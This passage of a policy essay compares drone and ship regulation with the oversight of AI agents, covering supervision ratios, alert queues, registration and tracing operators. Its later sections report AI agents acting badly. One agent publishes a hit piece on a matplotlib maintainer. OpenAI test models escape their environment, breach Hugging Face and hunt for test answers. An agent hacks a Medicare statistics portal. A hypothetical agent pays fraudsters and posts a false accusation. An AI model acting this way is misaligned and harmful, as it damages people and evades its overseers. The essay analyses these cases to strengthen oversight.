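What counts as a breach changes too. A pilot is judged mainly on how a flight went, but a company can break many of the proposed rules before anything takes off, or without an accident. For example, staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24. The company would be in breach if a coordinator was on duty for a sixteenth hour or a training record was missing, even if every package arrived.

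Individuals would remain traceable because the company would have to record each flight's route, purpose and assigned staff by name. It would also have to report losses of control, security breaches that led to them, and any operation that caused more than $500 in property damage. The Transportation Security Administration would screen supervisors and coordinators, and could check their fingerprints and criminal records. This screening could keep a person out of the job, but it is meant to find security threats, so a coordinator who had poor judgment but posed no threat would pass.

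The reporting rule would be worth copying for AI agents. A $500 threshold is low enough to catch many small failures that nobody sues over. In the importer's case, a regulator would learn of the lost deposit and of similar losses at other customers of the same software company. Damage to a reputation is hard to value in dollars right away, so the false accusation would need a separate trigger, such as a complaint from the rival.

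Withdrawing a company's permit is a severe penalty, which may be a weakness. Unlike suspending one pilot, it grounds the whole fleet and cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. A regulator may hesitate to do that to a company that delivers medicines or inspects power lines, so it needs smaller penalties as well. The same would be true of a software company whose agents handled purchasing for thousands of businesses.

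### What the pilots object to

In *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, Daleo reported a stark divide between pilots' groups and the companies that fly drones commercially. They disagree, among other things, about whether the people overseeing these flights should be pilots.

The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of 39 unions that includes the airline pilots' union, wants remote pilots to have training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots. The FAA disagrees, according to TTD's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025). It thinks conventional certification does not suit drones that largely fly themselves, because that certification assumes a pilot who looks out for other aircraft, talks to air traffic control and monitors the instruments. TTD replies that the remote operator still has many of these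 responsibilities, at least in part.

The FAA seems right that a commercial pilot's certificate would test many skills that a coordinator never uses. But deciding when to interrupt software that is usually right also takes skill, and the proposal does little to ensure that coordinators have it. TTD considers five supervised hours too few compared with the minimum of 25 hours that airline and charter pilots spend flying paying passengers or cargo under a check pilot. It also objects that the five hours could all be training flights. This objection looks stronger, because 25 uneventful hours might teach a coordinator little more than five. A better test would include failures staged without warning.

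TTD also worries that each company would set its own standards. Companies would train their own staff, and TTD, like the airline pilots' union, doubts that the FAA could keep track of how proficient they were. It suggests something like airline pilots' line checks, in which an examiner watches the pilot at work. It also says mechanics' qualifications could "vary drastically from operator to operator". Letting companies set their own standards is probably the most serious difficulty with the company model in general, because the company that decides how well to train its coordinators also earns money from every flight they allow to continue.

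The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which has 300,000 members, concentrates on a different proposed rule, under which a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position electronically would often have to give way to a drone. The crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports, in the airspace around the busiest ones, and over the most crowded places. AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modeled how likely pilots of crewed aircraft were to see small drones near airports. The probability was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones the size that hobbyists fly.

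If these figures are even roughly right, the rule would make a pilot responsible for avoiding something the pilot usually cannot see. This capability gap would burden an outsider who gets no benefit from the drone. Pilots could escape the duty by buying a transmitter, but transmitters fail, and AOPA notes that their signals are less reliable at low altitude. AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft in all airspace. The FAA proposed this for the airspace around the busiest airports, reasoning that low-flying traffic is densest there. According to Pilot Institute, it also proposed this for flights over the most crowded places. AOPA replies that crop sprayers, seaplanes and emergency helicopters fly low in many other places.

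The equivalent for AI agents would be a rule that anyone dealing with an agent had to detect its mistakes. The importer's rival would then be partly at fault for not noticing the false accusation quickly enough. The pilots' experience suggests that such a rule may give this duty to the people least able to perform it, though shifting the duty is tempting when a new industry finds a safeguard expensive.

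The third complaint comes from small drone businesses. DroneXL (2025) reported that Pilot Institute had sent the FAA a 28-page comment warning that Part 108 could shut out thousands of current operators and favor large, well-funded companies. Pilot Institute has a commercial interest, since it sells training to people who want a pilot's certificate. But its concern has some basis, because the proposal would stop Part 107 pilots from applying for BVLOS waivers. Somebody who now works alone would have to apply for a permit 120 days in advance and have an organization able to meet its terms.

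Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* defends the split between permits and certificates because the permit spares small operators unnecessary bureaucracy. This is true compared with a certificate, but the permit could still be a heavier burden than a single pilot and a single waiver. A similar rule for AI agents might lead small firms to stop running their own agents and rent them from a few large operators, which would make the operators easier to supervise and the market less competitive.

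AOPA agrees with the FAA that a published set of rules should replace the waivers, and calls the proposal a starting point. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to hear more about right of way and electronic broadcasting (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). As of 3 December 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since July, and the legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December. The final version may therefore change any of these provisions, including the lack of a pilot's certificate requirement.

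### One master or one company

Part 107 treats the remote pilot much as the MASS Code treats a ship's master. Part 108 would divide the roles that these rules keep together. The company would hold the permission to fly, the supervisor would have final authority, and the coordinator would have the controls.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which decisions matter most. When software flies the drone, much of the danger comes from choices the company makes in advance, such as the routes, the weather limits and the number of coordinators on duty. A pilot who joins the night shift has to work within these choices. Making that pilot the main responsible party would be unfair and not very useful, since the company, not the pilot, can hire more staff or redesign a route.

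The Company may not overrule the master on safety, even when safety conflicts with the schedule. The FAA's fact sheet describes intervening as the coordinators' job but mentions no comparable protection for a coordinator who intervenes against the company's wishes. The supervisor's "final authority" could provide some protection if it means that the company's managers cannot overrule the supervisor. But the supervisor may be off duty at night, and the coordinator may have only seconds to decide.

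Shipping already combines the two models by giving duties to both the Company and the master. For the importer's agent, the software company could hold the permit and be responsible for the spending limits, the document checks and the staffing of a night desk. The person at that desk could have a legal right to stop any agent without asking a manager, and protection from dismissal for doing so. But one person could not serve as the master of every agent the company runs if that meant knowing what each was trying to buy and what it was likely to do next.

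## How many machines one person can supervise

The supervision ratio, meaning the number of machines one person oversees at the same time, largely determines whether a named supervisor has real control or faces a capability gap. A person watching one machine can usually follow what it is doing and step in when it goes wrong, but a person watching a hundred, with the same title and stop button, may be busy with one machine when another needs help.

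The ratio also affects profits, so companies want it to be high. DroneDJ's *One pilot for 20 delivery drones?* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that delivering one package by drone would cost about $1.50 to $2 if one person could manage 20 drones, in line with an electric car delivering five packages. The chief executive of Matternet, a drone delivery company, told DroneDJ that 20 was also the target in its own models. But these models estimate cost, not how many drones a person can actually manage, which depends on how often the drones need help, how long each problem takes to fix, and how long the others can safely wait.

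### Ratios the FAA has approved

The ratios that the FAA has approved by waiver vary widely:

- 50 drones (Wing). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing ran from 28 May to 31 August 2025. It allowed flights only in areas closed to everyone except people taking part in the operation.
- 30 drones (Percepto). This company inspects industrial sites. Its press release, carried in The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023), announced a waiver for the whole country with nobody on site.
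- 20 drones (Matternet). The April 2023 waiver was valid only at the company's test site in Pittsburg, California, and required a visual observer, who watches the sky for other aircraft.
- 10 drones (Zipline). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for this delivery company's flights at two sites runs from November 2025 to July 2027. The drones may fly out of the pilot's sight, but only with visual observers and in closed areas, and they may not carry other people's goods for pay.
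- 6 drones (Zipline's delivery arm). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for these flights runs from January 2025 to September 2028. The drones may pass briefly over people and moving vehicles, and must have parachutes.
- 6 drones (Sunflower Labs). Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports this ratio for drones that guard property.
- 5 drones (Wing again). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2024) runs from December 2024 to December 2028. It allows speeds of up to 150 miles per hour, in daylight, with visual observers and in closed areas.

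In the summer of 2025 Wing therefore held one waiver that allowed 50 drones per pilot and another that allowed 5. Neither waiver includes a reason for its limit, but speed is the obvious difference. The observers for the faster drones must watch at least two miles of airspace around them. A drone at 150 miles per hour covers two miles in 48 seconds, so if another aircraft appears at the edge of that area, the pilot has at most that long to act, and less if the two are flying towards each other.

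The highest ratio applied where the fewest people were at risk. If one of Wing's 50 drones failed while the pilot was dealing with another, it would come down in an area closed to the public. Zipline's delivery waiver, which allows flights over passers-by, has a limit of six drones per pilot. The ratio of 50 is therefore poor evidence that one person could supervise 50 drones over a town, or 50 AI purchasing agents with access to real bank accounts.

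Wing's 50 drones also needed little steering. They followed preset routes inside an electronic boundary, and each had a separate system for ending the flight safely if the main controls failed. The pilot's equipment had to alert the pilot if a drone left its boundary, lost its link or performed badly. A software company that wanted one person to supervise 50 AI agents would need equivalents, such as spending limits that apply even when nobody is monitoring the agents.

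The number of machines per pilot also depends on whether it counts drones in the air or all installed systems. Sunflower Labs' drones can each fly for up to eight hours a day, so the company calculates that a pilot limited to six in the air can support at least 18 installed systems. This works if flights are spread evenly over the day. If a storm or a wave of burglaries sets off ten systems at once, four drones have to stay on the ground or the pilot has to exceed the limit.

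### Fleet caps are a different kind of limit

The proposed Part 108 would cap how many drones a permit holder may operate at once. *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (Sloane, 2025) lists caps of 100 for package delivery, 25 for farming, surveying, government work, training and demonstrations, and one for recreation. Flight tests have no cap but must take place over very sparsely populated land. Supply Chain Dive also gives 100 for delivery, and Woolpert's *Part 108* gives 25 for surveying. The farming cap is less certain because *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) puts it at 10 unless the FAA authorizes more.

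A certificate would generally allow a larger fleet, but Woolpert reports that the cap for surveying would stay at 25 even with one.

A fleet cap limits how much harm one company can do, but not how many drones each person supervises. A delivery company with 100 drones in the air could have 100 flight coordinators watching them, or two. The proposal sets a separate, vaguer limit on this. As Nilsson summarizes it, no coordinator may manage more drones than they can safely handle in normal and emergency conditions, judged by FAA-approved standards.

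Those standards do not exist yet, so Sloane, who co-founded a drone software company, expects a limit of one drone per coordinator until they do, with waivers for anything more. According to its fact sheet, the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* says that one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet on routine automated missions, such as inspecting substations, but only one drone at a time under more restrictive permits.

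Limiting the coordinator's controls could also let one person supervise more drones. Sloane explains that coordinators could tell a drone to change altitude, change heading or return to base, but could not fly it by hand. Commands like these take seconds. Some commenters, whose views DLA Piper (2025) summarizes, object that these limits remove the safety backstop of human intervention. The objection has merit, because a short menu of commands makes a coordinator faster in situations that the designers foresaw but may leave them with nothing useful to do in others.

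A person supervising a purchasing agent could handle most problems with a similar menu. "Pause", "cancel the payment" and "take down the post" would have dealt with most of what went wrong for the importer that night, although removing the post would not have made people who had already read the accusation forget it.

### Ships: a staffing plan and no number

The main text of the MASS Code sets no ratio of ships to supervisors. Each ship should have only one responsible master at any given time, but the Code does not limit a master to one ship. Instead, the flag state must be satisfied with the staffing.

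A remote operations centre running several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship. It should also have a master plan that covers watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them. Every flag state that issued one of these documents should approve the plan. Staffing should account for fatigue and be sufficient for emergencies and fallback states as well as normal operation.

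If a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review, because operators might then have to choose between emergencies on the two ships.

The Code also provides that workstations showing alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A centre can meet these conditions only if someone is free to sit at the other workstation. If one master has three ships and one catches fire, someone else needs to attend to the other two, which may also need another master.

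Approving each centre separately gives IMO's members flexibility, and it is practical because ships are expensive and a centre adds them slowly. But a software company might sign up a hundred customers in a week. The importer's agent engaged a second agent in the middle of the night, which doubled the number of agents working for the importer before anyone could have reviewed the change.

### The fan-out formula

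Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the largest number of machines that one person can handle. They estimate it with a simple formula based on two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it running well again.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

While one machine runs by itself, the person supervising it can attend to others in turn. If an AI agent can work for 59 minutes before it needs one minute of help, the supervisor can help 59 other agents in that time, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 60.

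This is a generous upper limit. It assumes that each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, whereas real problems bunch together. It also assumes that the supervisor works every minute of the shift, with no breaks and no time lost switching between agents. Interaction time may grow with the number of agents, because someone supervising 60 needs longer to work out what each one was doing. The formula also leaves out how long a machine waits for help and the consequences of the wait.

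### How long alerts wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can account for part of what fan-out omits. Suppose each machine raises one alert an hour on average, at random times, and one supervisor handles the alerts in the order they arrive. Handling times vary randomly and average 60 seconds.

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Mean wait before handling starts | Alerts that wait over a minute |
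|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 7 seconds | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 30% |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 71% |

With *n* machines, the supervisor is busy *n*/60 of the time, and the mean wait is *n*/(60 − *n*) minutes. Going from 20 machines to 50 multiplies the work by two and a half and the mean wait by ten. At 60 machines, the maximum under the fan-out formula, the queue grows without limit.

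The model somewhat overestimates waits for large fleets because it lets a machine that is already waiting raise more alerts. If waiting machines raise no further alerts, the mean wait with 50 machines falls to about three minutes, while the wait with 20 barely changes. Waits with 20 machines are short because the supervisor is free for two-thirds of the shift. A manager who wanted to cut costs might mistake that free time for room to add machines.

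The more serious weakness is the assumption that alerts are independent. If one fault makes all 20 machines raise an alert at once, the last one waits 19 minutes on average. How likely this is depends on what the machines share. Drones share satellite navigation, and AI agents may share a model, a server host and the software company's standing instructions. A bad update to the model could affect every customer's agent within minutes.

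Wing's waiver required that a failure in one drone not interfere with the others, but this does not help when the same fault affects all of them. Zipline's waiver for 10 drones comes closer to solving this because it requires operations to stop as soon as it is safe if the satellite navigation signal is lost. A supervisor with one control that pauses all 20 machines needs about as long to deal with a shared fault as with a single alert. Pausing every AI purchasing agent for an hour would annoy customers but rarely endanger anyone.

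The same ratio can also give very different waits. If two supervisors share 40 machines, there are still 20 machines per person, but the mean wait falls from 30 seconds to less than 8, because an alert waits only when both people are busy. But sharing makes it harder to say who is in charge. Zipline's delivery waiver requires a dedicated pilot for each operating area, who may not take on a second area at the same time, and the MASS Code calls for one master per ship. One solution would be to give each agent a named supervisor and let any colleague on duty stop it.

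### What happens to people at high and low workloads

The calculation assumes that a supervisor performs equally well however busy the shift is. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested this assumption with 42 US Navy personnel. In a simulation, each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

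In the queueing example, a supervisor of 42 machines is busy 70% of the time, and the mean wait is already over two minutes. A supervisor of 50 machines would probably handle alerts badly as well as late. The 70% threshold comes from one demanding military task, so it may differ for somebody checking invoices.

Too little work is also a problem because supervisors get distracted. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran four-hour simulations in which the vehicles needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, so it may be enough for a supervisor to keep checking back.

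Having few machines per supervisor does not guarantee good supervision. The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a human driver aboard with no other car to watch. The MASS Code calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but gives no method. An organization whose staff monitor AI agents overnight could plant fake problems among the real ones and record how many the staff catch.

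### When harm takes seconds

An AI agent can send a payment or publish a post within seconds of deciding to. If an alert goes out ten seconds before the harm becomes irreversible, and alerts and handling times are as in the example above, a supervisor of 20 agents fails to deal with about 89% of the alerts in time. A supervisor of one agent still misses about 85%, because most problems take longer than ten seconds to handle even when nothing else is waiting. A strict limit on the ratio would be very expensive for the software company and would prevent almost no harm.

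Delaying the action works much better. If the software holds every large payment for ten minutes after an alert, a supervisor of 20 agents misses the deadline only about once in 800 alerts. But a supervisor of 50 agents misses it for about 19% of alerts. The number of agents per supervisor therefore matters once the hold is long enough for a person to act. A small importer could probably tolerate a ten-minute hold on a $40,000 deposit at night, and could tolerate a much longer one on a public accusation. Holds would be harder to accept for agents that trade shares or respond to cyberattacks.

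Requiring approval for every act is not a good substitute. If an agent handles 40 items an hour and each takes a minute to check, that one agent takes up two-thirds of a person's time. Users also tend to approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. Programmers can often test or undo a coding agent's work, but a payment to a fraudster is harder to undo.

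Inattention can also make a night desk look efficient. If its staff spend five seconds on each alert instead of 60, the queue of alerts disappears and the recorded response times are excellent. A regulator that looked only at waiting times would reward the desk whose staff clicked "approve" fastest, so it would also need to know how often staff catch real errors.

Some errors raise no alert. The importer's agent accepted the forged documents as genuine, so it may have detected no problem to report. To find such errors, someone has to read the records of agents that seem to be working well. If the supervisor of 20 agents spends one minute an hour on each agent's records, the workload rises from 33% to 67%, close to the 70% at which Cummings and Guerlain expect trouble. A ratio of agents to supervisors that is safe for answering alerts may therefore be too high if supervisors must also look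 for hidden errors.

A software company can let one person supervise many more agents by reducing the number of alerts. If each agent raised one alert a day instead of one an hour, a supervisor could handle 480 agents with the same waits as for 20. This is an improvement if there are fewer alerts because the agents make fewer mistakes. But the company could also reduce alerts by making its alarms less sensitive, so a regulator that approved a high ratio would also need evidence of how many problems the alarms miss.

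The number of AI agents may be unclear. The FAA can count drones by their registration numbers, but an AI agent can start several copies of itself for one task and shut them down a minute later. A limit of 20 agents per person would be easy to get around by giving one agent the work of ten.

Counting consequential acts would probably work better than counting agents. The rule could limit how many payments above a certain size, new suppliers or public posts one person is responsible for checking in an hour, with the software holding the rest until someone is free. Checking 20 such acts an hour, at one minute each, would take a third of a supervisor's time, however many agents had proposed them.

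## Registration, identification and operators who were never found

Anyone with a claim against a machine's operator has to identify the machine, link it to a person or company, and bring that person or company before a court or regulator. With a car, the license plate identifies the machine and the registration record links it to a keeper, but a keeper who has moved abroad may still be hard to bring to court. Investigators of ships and drones have failed at each of these steps, and victims of AI agents are starting to face the same problems.

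### Ship registers and the IMO number

Each country sets its own conditions for registering ships. Some registers, known as "flags of convenience", accept ships whose owners have no real connection with the country. An owner can also rename a ship or move it to another register. Larger seagoing ships therefore carry an IMO number, which stays with the ship through every change of name, flag and owner. SOLAS requires this number to be permanently marked on the ship.

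The number makes it hard to lose track of a ship, but it is much less useful for identifying the people behind it. The registered owner is often a company that exists only to own that ship, and its shareholders may be companies too, so an inspector can know exactly which ship has come into port without knowing who profits from it.

### Drone registration and Remote ID

In the United States, owners must register most drones and mark them with a registration number. The FAA (2019) acknowledged that the number normally identifies the owner only if somebody can physically examine the drone. Hobbyists could also use one number for several drones.

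The FAA therefore proposed Remote ID, under which a drone in flight transmits an identifying code, its own position and the position of its control station. The code could be the drone's serial number or, for more privacy, a random code that lasts for one flight. Neither contains a name, so police have to match the code with a registration record. The position of the control station may help them more if they are quick, because they can go there and find the pilot without checking the registration. An AI agent's network address, by contrast, usually leads to a data center, and the people who run the agent could be anywhere.

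The FAA originally wanted most drones to send this information over the internet as well. The current rules rely on a direct broadcast, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. To pick it up, somebody with a receiver has to be near the drone while it is flying.

### Gatwick: no machine to trace

On 19 December 2018, drone sightings shut the runway at Gatwick Airport, near London. The airport suspended flights for 30 hours, and airlines cancelled or delayed about 1,000. According to BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack*, Sussex Police received 129 reports, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, including a pilot and airport police. From these statements they concluded that there were 12 periods of drone activity over three days, six of them with two drones flying at once. They identified and ruled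 out 96 people of interest. After spending £790,000, mostly on the response at the airport, they had no realistic lines of inquiry left.

The police had many descriptions, but no drone led them to an operator. They could not be sure how many of the sightings mattered, because some may have been of their own drones, The Journal reported.

The police also arrested the wrong people. Armed officers raided a local couple's home and held them for 36 hours, although the couple owned no drones and had been at work during the sightings. Giordano (2020) reported in *Gatwick Airport drone arrest couple to receive £200,000 police payout* that the police settled the couple's claim out of court. Of the £200,000, the couple received £55,000 and £145,000 covered legal costs, according to The National's *Couple wrongly arrested over Gatwick drones awarded compensation*.

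Remote ID would probably not have identified the culprit, since anyone who set out to close an airport could have disabled it or flown a drone without it. But it could have helped police rule out drones, including their own. The FAA had this use in mind when it argued that Remote ID would help separate pilots who follow the rules from possible threats.

The importer's rival could make a similar mistake. The accusation might appear under an account name that anyone could have chosen. If the rival guessed that another competitor was responsible and said so publicly, it might defame an innocent company.

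### Los Angeles: a pilot found within weeks

Investigators had more evidence after a drone hit an aircraft fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles on 9 January 2025. The drone's pilot had launched it from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, he flew it more than a mile and a half toward the fire, where the FAA had banned drones, and lost sight of it. The drone made a hole about three by six inches in the aircraft's left wing.

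DroneXL (2025) reported that the aircraft was out of service for five days, and that FBI agents and local police went from house to house collecting security footage. They also had at least pieces of the drone, which appear in an FBI photograph published by DroneXL (2026).

By 31 January the pilot had agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor. His sentence was two weeks in prison and a month of home detention, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks*. AIN (2025) put his fines and restitution at more than $150,000. The repairs cost at least $65,169.

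All three steps succeeded, but the case is weak evidence for registration or Remote ID. When it announced the plea, the Justice Department did not explain how the FBI found the pilot. The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which in its standard form weighs just under 0.55 pounds, the weight at which hobbyists have to register a drone and use Remote ID, so the pilot may not have had to do either.

The pilot was also unusually easy to prosecute. He lived nearby, he had apparently not planned to commit a crime and so had little reason to cover his tracks, and an American court clearly had jurisdiction. The FBI had good reason to spend agents' time on the case because the collision had disabled a firefighting aircraft during a disaster. It would be unlikely to search house to house over a small importer's $40,000 loss.

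### Police who could not look up the code

Police depend on the register in routine cases. According to GAO, finding the operator is one of the biggest challenges for police responding to unauthorized drone flights. Remote ID was supposed to help. The FAA's grace period for pilots and manufacturers to comply with it ended on 16 March 2024, according to DroneLife (2024).

Three months later, GAO published its audit. The tribal, state and local police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building an interface through which police could retrieve registration details, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an application to connect to it, but neither agency had a plan or a date for release. According to Fox News, local police still could not search the registration data themselves in late 2024, when people across the northeastern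 states reported mysterious drones.

GAO's later updates show some progress. By January 2026 the FAA had built its interface and agreed to let Homeland Security use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and had no direct access to the FAA's drone data. In March 2026 FAA officials showed local and state police how to use an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application by August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

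GAO asked what police knew but did not count how often they had identified a drone, so it remains unclear how much these changes have helped. But for well over a year, the FAA required pilots to broadcast a code that most local police could not look up for themselves.

A similar gap could easily arise for AI agents. If a government required each agent to carry an identifying code, as some proposals suggest, the importer's rival would need a place to look up the code and someone who could respond at night. A register whose staff took up to a month to answer written requests would help a lawyer prepare a claim, but it would not help get the accusation taken down.

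### The *Eagle S*: officers known by name

Some shipowners deliberately defeat registration. A ship under a false flag carries papers naming a register that has no record of it, so the government responsible for that register has never inspected the ship and cannot identify its owner. Shell companies can conceal the owner even when the flag is real. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* describes Russia's "shadow fleet" as up to 1,000 aging ships with obscure ownership that sail under flags of convenience to export sanctioned goods, mainly oil.

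The *Eagle S*, a tanker in this fleet, was actually registered in the Cook Islands. On 25 December 2024 it dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers along the bed of the Gulf of Finland, breaking a power cable between Finland and Estonia and four telecommunications cables. Finnish authorities identified the ship that day and contacted it while the damage was still going on. The crew replied that both anchors were up and secured, which a court later found to be false. The ship dragged its anchor for more than three hours before armed units boarded it by helicopter.

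Finland charged the captain and two other officers, who blamed a technical fault. The authorities had identified the ship and linked it to named people, but the case failed at the third step. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges and related damages claims because it could not apply Finnish criminal law, according to The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025). The court relied on Article 97 of UNCLOS, which left any prosecution to the flag state (the Cook Islands) or the officers' home countries (Georgia and India). Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, objected that ships with an indifferent flag state could now break cables without consequences.

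Prosecutors appealed, and the Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 27 August 2026 (Conradi and Bräysy, 2026, *The Eagle S case*). The court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, in which case Finland could not have prosecuted anyone for the drop. But it held that what the crew did after the authorities made contact was no longer a "maritime accident", so Article 97 did not apply. It also held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because the damage and its effects on power and telecommunications occurred there.

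The appeal court's reasoning seems better suited to remote harm because it stops operators from escaping prosecution simply by staying outside the country they damage. The ruling came too late to have much effect on these officers, who had left Finland after the first ruling and are unlikely to agree to return, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*. The parties had until 26 October 2026 to ask Finland's Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

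The cable's owners are claiming about €105 million from the three officers, a sum few ships' officers could pay. Even if the trial had been completed, the owners might have had to bear most of the loss unless they could also recover money from the shipowner or an insurer.

The importer might face the same difficulty with the second agent's owner. Suppose the owner was identified as an individual in a country that ignores foreign judgments. On the appeal court's reasoning, the importer's home country could claim jurisdiction because the money was lost there, but somebody would still have to find the owner's assets or persuade the other country to help.

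### An AI agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a volunteer much as the importer's agent attacked its rival. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change submitted by an account named crabby-rathbun. The account responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

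Shambaugh could see the account and the blog but not who ran them. He publicly asked the operator to come forward, and said they could prove their role anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Activity records showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. From this and other evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% probability that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% probability that a human had only pretended to be an agent, which left even the involvement of a machine uncertain.

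The operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces a statement in which the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and had its own accounts. When it asked how to reply to people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder, the operator also apologized conditionally for any harm the experiment had done. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

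The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider probably saw some ordinary programming and perhaps one bad-tempered blog post.

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable" on The Shamblog and asked for rules on ownership traceability. "Untraceable" may be slightly too strong, because the website that hosted the account and the companies that supplied the models may have held email addresses or payment details, which a court might have ordered them to hand over. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location, which he declined to publish to avoid a witch hunt. But a volunteer could hardly be expected to take several companies to court to identify the operator, who could have avoided most of these records by running a freely available model on a home computer.

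The anonymous statement also shows that a person can be linked to a machine without becoming accountable for it. The operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of control. Shambaugh could ask for the agent to be shut down, and its account soon went inactive, but he still had nobody to sue because the operator was anonymous.

### Intrusions that only the operator could explain

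On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers and taken credentials. Its staff could reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered them. The agents had worked from many short-lived computing environments, and the systems controlling them ran on public services.

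Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that models OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but had not been able to identify the attacker from its detailed record of the attack.

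The other victim, Services Australia, did not know that there was anyone to look for. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by the agency, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way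 too long" to disclose the breach.

In both cases the company itself revealed that the machine was its own. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its records and admitting what it found, and an operator with poorer records or more to lose might never have done so. But OpenAI waited four weeks between recording the Australian breach and reporting it, which is hard to excuse. A legal deadline would address that delay, much as Part 108 would require drone companies to report losses of control. OpenAI also took eight weeks to notice the breach, and only better monitoring would have shortened that.

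### What the importer and its rival could trace

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin identity" for the link between an AI system's action and a human principal, and compares it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Because of those rules, the $40,000 deposit is probably the easiest of the importer's problems to trace, since the receiving bank should have a name on file. However, a careful fraudster will have used somebody else's account and quickly moved the money on.

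The accusation is harder to trace. If it appeared under the importer's own name, the rival would know at once whom to contact. If the agent had opened a new account to post it, the rival would have to ask the publishing platform, which might have only an email address the agent had created. The software company could probably match the post to the importer, but the rival would first have to find out that the company was involved.

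The second agent could be the hardest to trace, because it may have shut down within minutes of finishing its work. A ship that breaks a cable still exists the next day, and the Los Angeles drone left pieces. The importer would have only the messages between the two agents, if its own agent had kept them. The simplest precaution would have been to program the purchasing agent not to engage or pay another agent without first recording a verified name and address for that agent's owner.

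## Accidents in which the person blamed had little control

Even when everyone knows who operated a machine, the wrong person may be held responsible for the harm it caused. The person closest to the machine is the easiest to blame, but may have had less influence over the outcome than a designer or manager elsewhere.

### The moral crumple zone

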